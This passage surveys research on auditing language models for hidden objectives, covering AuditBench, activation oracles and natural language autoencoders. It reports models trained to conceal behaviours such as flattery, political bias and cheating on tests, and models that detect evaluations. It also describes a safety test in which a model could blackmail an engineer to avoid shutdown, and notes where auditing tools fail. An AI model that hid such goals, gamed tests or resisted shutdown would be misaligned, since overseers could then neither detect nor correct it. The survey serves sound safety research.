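In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a similar way. Two questioning techniques that had exposed the original model in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples almost never worked on the new one. Using a general-purpose sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents, the researchers found a feature that was active when the model exploited the supposed preferences. In Llama before this training, though, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor who relied on a label based on that text could have missed the feature's importance. The researchers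 don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

People can audit a model for a hidden objective only once, because afterwards they know what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an audit any number of times. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising only people who work at Anthropic.

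Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from documents that describe it and two from conversations that demonstrate it. Within each pair, one model was trained less strongly against confessing than the other. The automated auditor tried 13 set-ups, one with ordinary conversation alone and 12 with an additional tool, and audited every model 16 times in each set-up. An audit succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

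| Set-up | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Three special questioning techniques, used by the auditor itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with a second language model writing many varied inputs | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the network's activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

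When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they gave slightly different figures of about 37 per cent for conversation and above 50 per cent for the best tools. In both sets of figures, the best tools only query the model, without needing its internals.

Tools that use internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. The five tools of this kind raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. The model in the original game had also learned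 from documents, so it may have been an unusually favourable target.

### Evidence that the auditor does not use

Some tools reliably produced evidence of a hidden behaviour but did not help the auditor find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it partly to auditors underusing the tools. One of the questioning techniques could reveal many behaviours, but the auditor did not try it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The version with automatic inputs did most of the questioning for the auditor, which probably explains much of its advantage.

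A tool can also distract the auditor. When the auditor read summaries of the Petri transcripts, it questioned the model only about a third as often as an auditor that had conversation alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, which were often wrong because Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. The tool meant to make answers more honest had a similar effect, because it often led models to report faults they did not have.

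An auditor can have relevant evidence and still fail to interpret it correctly. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. Its learned features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A person who already suspected cheating could have confirmed it in a few questions. The Petri summaries for another model described how its enthusiasm grew during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

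These failures come from one fairly small auditing model, and a more capable one might use the same evidence better. They still show why testing the tool alone can exaggerate its value.

### Activation oracles

A list of learned features leaves much of the interpretation to the auditor, while newer methods return sentences. These written explanations don't fit the four kinds of output, because a sentence about a network's activity isn't the activity itself or a data point, and it doesn't imitate the model's predictions. It also differs from the text that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote beside charts to describe another method's output.

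An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, the lists of numbers that model computes at particular tokens. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about the words before or after a passage. The oracle received only the activations and the question.

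To insert an activation v into the oracle, the program adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The formula scales v to the length of h so that activations from different layers have a comparable effect.

One test used models that hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used model internals. On a test with secret instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. In AuditBench, activation oracles were one of the two strongest tools that use internals. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 14 out of 16.

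*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might score highly by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about people and then used a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered questions about the person correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained versions. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 per cent. Oracles can therefore recover some information that is not in the text, but most of their answers on this test were wrong.

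Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess incorrectly, and that they don't express uncertainty because nobody trained them to. The answers also don't show how the model processes information. A question can suggest its own answer, so an auditor who asks whether the model is hiding something may get a plausible story whatever the activations contain. In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10 per cent.

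### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe an activation without being given a question. One network, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the audited model. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately from them.

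The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the R² of the surrogates in the loan example, applied to activations instead of predictions:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average over all activations. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Reconstructing an activation from its written explanation measures the explanation's fidelity without requiring a human judge or a known right answer. The reconstructor has no access to the original activation, so a vague description that would fit any text should score badly.

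But a high score doesn't guarantee a readable description. In early runs, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the score kept rising, because the two networks can develop a private code. The researchers prevented this by first training both networks on text summaries and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information must have been in the words' ordinary meaning.

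### What rebuilding cannot test

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score measures the wrong thing, because a description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. They imagine a description that first links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and then interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the score would be the same without the interpretation, and a false account of the state's purpose would score equally well if its wording led to a similar activation.

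Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested part of this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for judging individual claims. The test used only claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check. It did not include the claims an auditor cares about, such as why the model gave an answer.

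Changing the model's activity provides stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbit words in that description with mouse words, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the couplet with a rhyme that fit the new description about half the time.

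In another experiment, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and repeated the procedure, odd answers became more common. This is more convincing evidence that the described state affects the output, because the edit did not name the new answer. Šekrst and Geld accept this but note that the state could be a belief about the reward or just a representation of the instructions, since the edit would affect either one in the same way.

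### Auditing without the training documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on the model from the original game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. In some runs the auditor had no training data to search. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of those runs with the descriptions and in less than 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known preferences of reward models.

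This goes beyond the original game, in which every successful team found the documents. But at least 85 per cent of the audits failed. When the auditor could search the part of the data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, because the descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer did not mention reward models.

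The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. Its descriptions could therefore draw on what it had learned as well as on the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor looking for clues, since the learned information came from the audited model, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what the audited model was processing at that moment.

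Anthropic has also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without stating this in its output. The descriptions contained such signs for 26 per cent of problems in a popular programming benchmark, but for less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let be used for training. The share generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. These results suggest that the descriptions reflect a real difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the model might only be representing how artificial a prompt looks, which would produce the same pattern.

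The method's most practical success was again in tracing a problem to training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

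### Errors in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in the descriptions. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails in the most important case, a hidden motive in a real model, because there may be no independent way to check for one.

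More training does not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as the FVE improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased in open models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The two studies used different models and measures, so both results may be right, but neither supports treating a better reconstruction as a more truthful description.

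Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same mismatch on auditing tasks with the open model Qwen3-8B. All their measures improved early in training, but the descriptions later became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and when an old book was written, even though reconstruction continued to improve. The researchers then added a reward for claims that a fact-checking language model could confirm. Using this reward for a short period made the descriptions more accurate, but when it was used throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer errors because its descriptions became vague.

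The verbalizer is also impractical for describing every token of a transcript longer than roughly ten thousand tokens, because it writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation.

### The model's own stated reasoning

The easiest written explanation to obtain is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Training usually rewards this reasoning for leading to a correct answer, just as it rewards the verbalizer's text for leading to a good reconstruction. Neither reward depends on whether the text accurately describes what happened inside the network.

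Šekrst and Geld cite experiments that show a gap between a model's written reasoning and how it reaches its answer. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors, and the final answer often stayed the same. It should have changed if it depended on the written steps. Turpin and colleagues put misleading hints in the prompt, and models followed them without mentioning them in their reasoning.

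A model's stated reasoning can still reveal things that the newer tools miss. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that this was a test showed up more often in what it wrote than in the autoencoder's descriptions. The researchers had described only 50 random tokens from each long response, so they could easily have missed a brief remark.

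Activation descriptions may also predict behaviour no better than ordinary text. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several tools that use activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If an auditor suspects that something visible in the prompt, such as a misleading hint, caused the behaviour, they can remove it and run the model again.
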